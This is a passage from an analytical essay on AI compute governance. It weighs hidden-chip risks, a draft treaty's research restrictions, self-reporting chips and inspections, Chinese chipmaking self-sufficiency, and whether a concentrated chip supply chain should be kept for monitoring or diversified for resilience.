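The fastest rate probably couldn't last for three years, but even the slowest would undermine the limit within that time. Hidden chips wouldn't wear out fast enough to compensate. If 5% failed each year, 86% would still work after three years, and each could do work that takes 27 chips today.

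The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Members would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues call this restriction controversial and normally a bad idea, but think an agreement would fail without it. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, say their production halt might delay dangerous AI by decades even without research restrictions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the estimates above, because even at the slowest rate, ten years of progress would make existing chips about 59,000 times as useful. The halt might slow that progress, since researchers also need chips for their experiments, but it would have to do so a great deal for the delay to last decades.

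Sastry and colleagues argue that better algorithms also help the leading developers, so the most capable models will probably still need the most chips. A regulator concerned with the most advanced models can therefore keep watching a few large buyers. This doesn't help if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, because each year more people can afford to train a model that has it. It also doesn't help after training, because a model that took 10,000 or more GPUs to train can run on a few.

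Developers may also learn to train large models across many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but the method makes it less certain that dangerous training needs one large, visible building.

### Does using the supply chain as a weapon weaken it?

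Ansari warns that governance based on concentrated chipmaking "is building on a foundation it cannot control". He cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation and lax ones let the rival evade them. China's progress so far fits this pattern better in etching and deposition than in lithography.

Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to measure and report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Forecasts of when China will make advanced chips with its own EUV machines range from about 2030 to the late 2030s, so the self-reporting chips could arrive soon enough or too late. Human inspectors could do much of the monitoring until the chips are ready, because physical access can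 often replace the missing technology.

Chinese self-sufficiency would weaken export controls more than it would weaken a treaty that China had joined. The United States can't withhold what China makes for itself, but treaty inspectors could still visit a Chinese plant as they would a Korean one. However, they could no longer check a factory's output against foreign records of the machines and memory delivered to it. The treaty's other members would also have less to threaten China with if it left.

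To prevent such a departure, the draft would give the United States a veto over China's equipment purchases, including those from other members. China seems unlikely to accept that after years of trying to escape the same dependence. It would get an equal veto over American purchases, but the United States and its allies already have most of the machines.

### Restraint or resilience?

Barnett calls the concentration of chipmaking "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". At a minimum, he wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. He argues that this would have few downsides today and would keep open the option of restraining AI later. He prefers to act early because nobody can predict when that option will disappear.

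Whether or not governments use it to restrain AI, concentration makes supply fragile and gives a few states and companies power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues warn that oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry and that large companies could influence the rules in their own favour. Ansari adds that countries with little or no advanced computing power would have hardly any influence over how others governed it.

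Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course is riskier. They argue that if a private company built superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Their case depends on how likely one thinks AI is to cause human extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 10%, as they say many experts do, will accept a fragile supply chain because the world can recover from a chip shortage. People who consider the danger remote will worry more about blockades, prices and the abuse of power, and will want as many independent suppliers as possible.

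Making the supply resilient and making it easy to monitor conflict less than they appear to, because inspectors care mainly about how many governments and plants they have to deal with, while buyers need factories that won't all fail at once. TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan reduce the risk from a war over Taiwan without adding another government for inspectors to deal with. A second source of substrate film in South Korea or the United States would also add resilience without adding a government. A new chip industry in a country that refused inspections would make the supply more resilient but much harder to monitor. Building only in countries that inspectors would have to visit anyway avoids most of that problem, but it leaves the same few governments in control of the supply.
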